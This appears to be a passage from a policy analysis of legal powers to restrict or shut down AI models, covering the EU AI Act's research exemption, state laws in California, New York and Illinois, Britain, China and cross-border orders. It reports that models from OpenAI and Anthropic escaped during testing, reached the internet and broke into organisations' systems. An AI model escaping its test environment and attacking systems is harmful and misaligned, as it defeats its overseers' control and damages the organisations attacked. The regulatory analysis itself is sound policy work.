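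A national authority investigating a hiring tool may also need details of the underlying model that only the developer has. If it can't get them, it can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply whatever the office considers relevant.

The arrangement for utilities is more awkward because the national authority supervises a safety component in a water system, while the Commission can ask for the withdrawal of the model it runs on. The AI Office must notify the national authority before it restricts or recalls a system, but Article 93 contains no such duty for models. The Commission could therefore disable a utility's software without first telling the authority that knows how the utility would cope.

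Much of this does not yet apply, because the amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### Whether the research exemption covers an escaped model

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are already in force, and it may formally use them for the first time in response to the summer's break-ins. Those include the OpenAI incident and others that Anthropic disclosed, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and got into the systems of three organisations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

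OpenAI and Anthropic both later handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). More than four months after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission had not yet decided whether to open a case.

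The main legal obstacle is the Act's research exemption, which lawmakers included to protect scientific freedom and innovation. The Act does not apply to models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over anything that happens in a test, even if the model gets out.

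One reply based on the Act's text is that the exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and a model that attacks a real company is no longer confined to a laboratory. But OpenAI did not choose to test its models on Hugging Face, so a court might not call this a real-world test. The other textual reply is that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, as the Commission has told MLex, though that would be a broad reading. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its position because deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty".

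The Commission's case looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the prototype. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, and the testing exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market. The Commission could argue that OpenAI had a duty to assess what a model on sale could do, and that the break-in showed it had failed to. OpenAI could reply that the version in the test, with its refusals reduced, was different from the one it had released. The prototype fits the exemption much better, although it was the more capable model.

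Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute objects to reading the Act as "a regulatory black hole" for experimental agents that escape. His objection is a good argument about what the law should cover, but it doesn't settle what the exemption means. Lagodinsky accepts that the Act would need updating if the exemption proved that broad.

Winning would not necessarily give the Commission a suitable power. Taking GPT-5.6 off the European market would not have affected the test. A request for measures to reduce the risk would be more useful, because it could require OpenAI to isolate its tests better and monitor them more closely. But the Commission would have to evaluate the model first, so this power can prevent a second escape but is unlikely to stop the first.

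### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

American states have passed laws on frontier models while Congress debates its own. None of the three main state laws appears to let an official order a dangerous model offline.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

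New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban, the closest any of the three came to controlling a release. Illinois's SB 315 has similar duties and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

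These laws may still help others act. A report that arrives within 72 hours could alert federal officials, and an auditor might find a weakness before an attacker does. An attorney general could also ask a court to intervene under another law, for instance if a developer had misled its customers about safety, but that would be slow and would not depend on how dangerous the model was. California's DMV can keep a Waymo car off the freeway within days, but no state agency currently has comparable power over a model that a San Francisco company serves worldwide.

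### Britain's data centres and China's filing system

One proposal discussed in Britain would let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, but no such power appears to have become law. The government would use it because of what the computers were doing, whereas Texas's authority to cut off data centres applies when electricity is short.

A power to shut down data centres would cover systems that market rules miss, because it works whether a model is public or internal, and no matter who holds the weights. It would have stopped a test like OpenAI's if the test had been running in Britain. But it would be as clumsy as cutting off a data centre's electricity, and British users could still reach models run in other countries. It makes most sense as a last resort against a system that its operator can't or won't stop.

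China regulates what companies offer to the public. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. That covers most public chatbots. Officials review the service before it launches, so in practice the filing works much like an approval.

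The same authorities can also order a provider to correct a violation, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, and retrain or otherwise correct the model. If a foreign service breaks Chinese law, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can have other bodies block access to it.

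China therefore comes closer than the United States or the EU to having one authority that both approves and suspends public AI services. But China is a poor test of whether a single authority catches dangerous models, because its rules are largely about content, including political content, and officials seldom have to defend a suspension in public. The measures set no clear conditions for restarting a suspended service. They also exclude research and services not offered to the public in mainland China, which leaves much the same gap as the European exemption. Other Chinese laws and informal pressure on companies may fill that gap.

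### Users in other countries

An order's effect abroad depends partly on how the developer can sort its users. Most national rules depend on where the user is, which a developer can usually estimate from an internet address or a billing record. The US order of June 2026 depended instead on the user's nationality.

Italy provides an example of a local stop. At the end of March 2023, its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy while keeping it running elsewhere. The authority published a list of changes it wanted, mostly about privacy notices, users' rights and age checks, and the service returned about four weeks after the order. Some Italians presumably got round the block with software that disguises their location. Such evasion matters little if an order is meant to protect those users' own data, but it could defeat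 an order meant to stop an attacker.

A European order under the AI Act would probably be similarly limited, since the Commission's powers concern the EU market. The developer might still stop everywhere, as Cruise and Waymo did after Californian orders. If the Commission found that a model could help people attack power grids, its developer would struggle to justify keeping it available in the United States.

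Foreign regulators often have less evidence than Washington. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reported, whereas US officials had tested the company's models before launch. The Commission can now demand access and fine a developer that refuses, wherever its headquarters are. Using that power may provoke US retaliation. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

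European governments have even less protection against an American order. The AI Act lets the Commission take a model off the market, but it doesn't let the Commission force a US company to keep one running when US law forbids it. A hospital in Lyon could lose access to a model because of a letter from the US government, and neither the hospital nor the French authorities would have a formal role in the decision.

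The hospital would be best protected if it downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own servers, as Hugging Face did in July, because no foreign government could then cut off its access. But if the model turned out to be dangerous, someone would have to persuade the hospital to switch it off.
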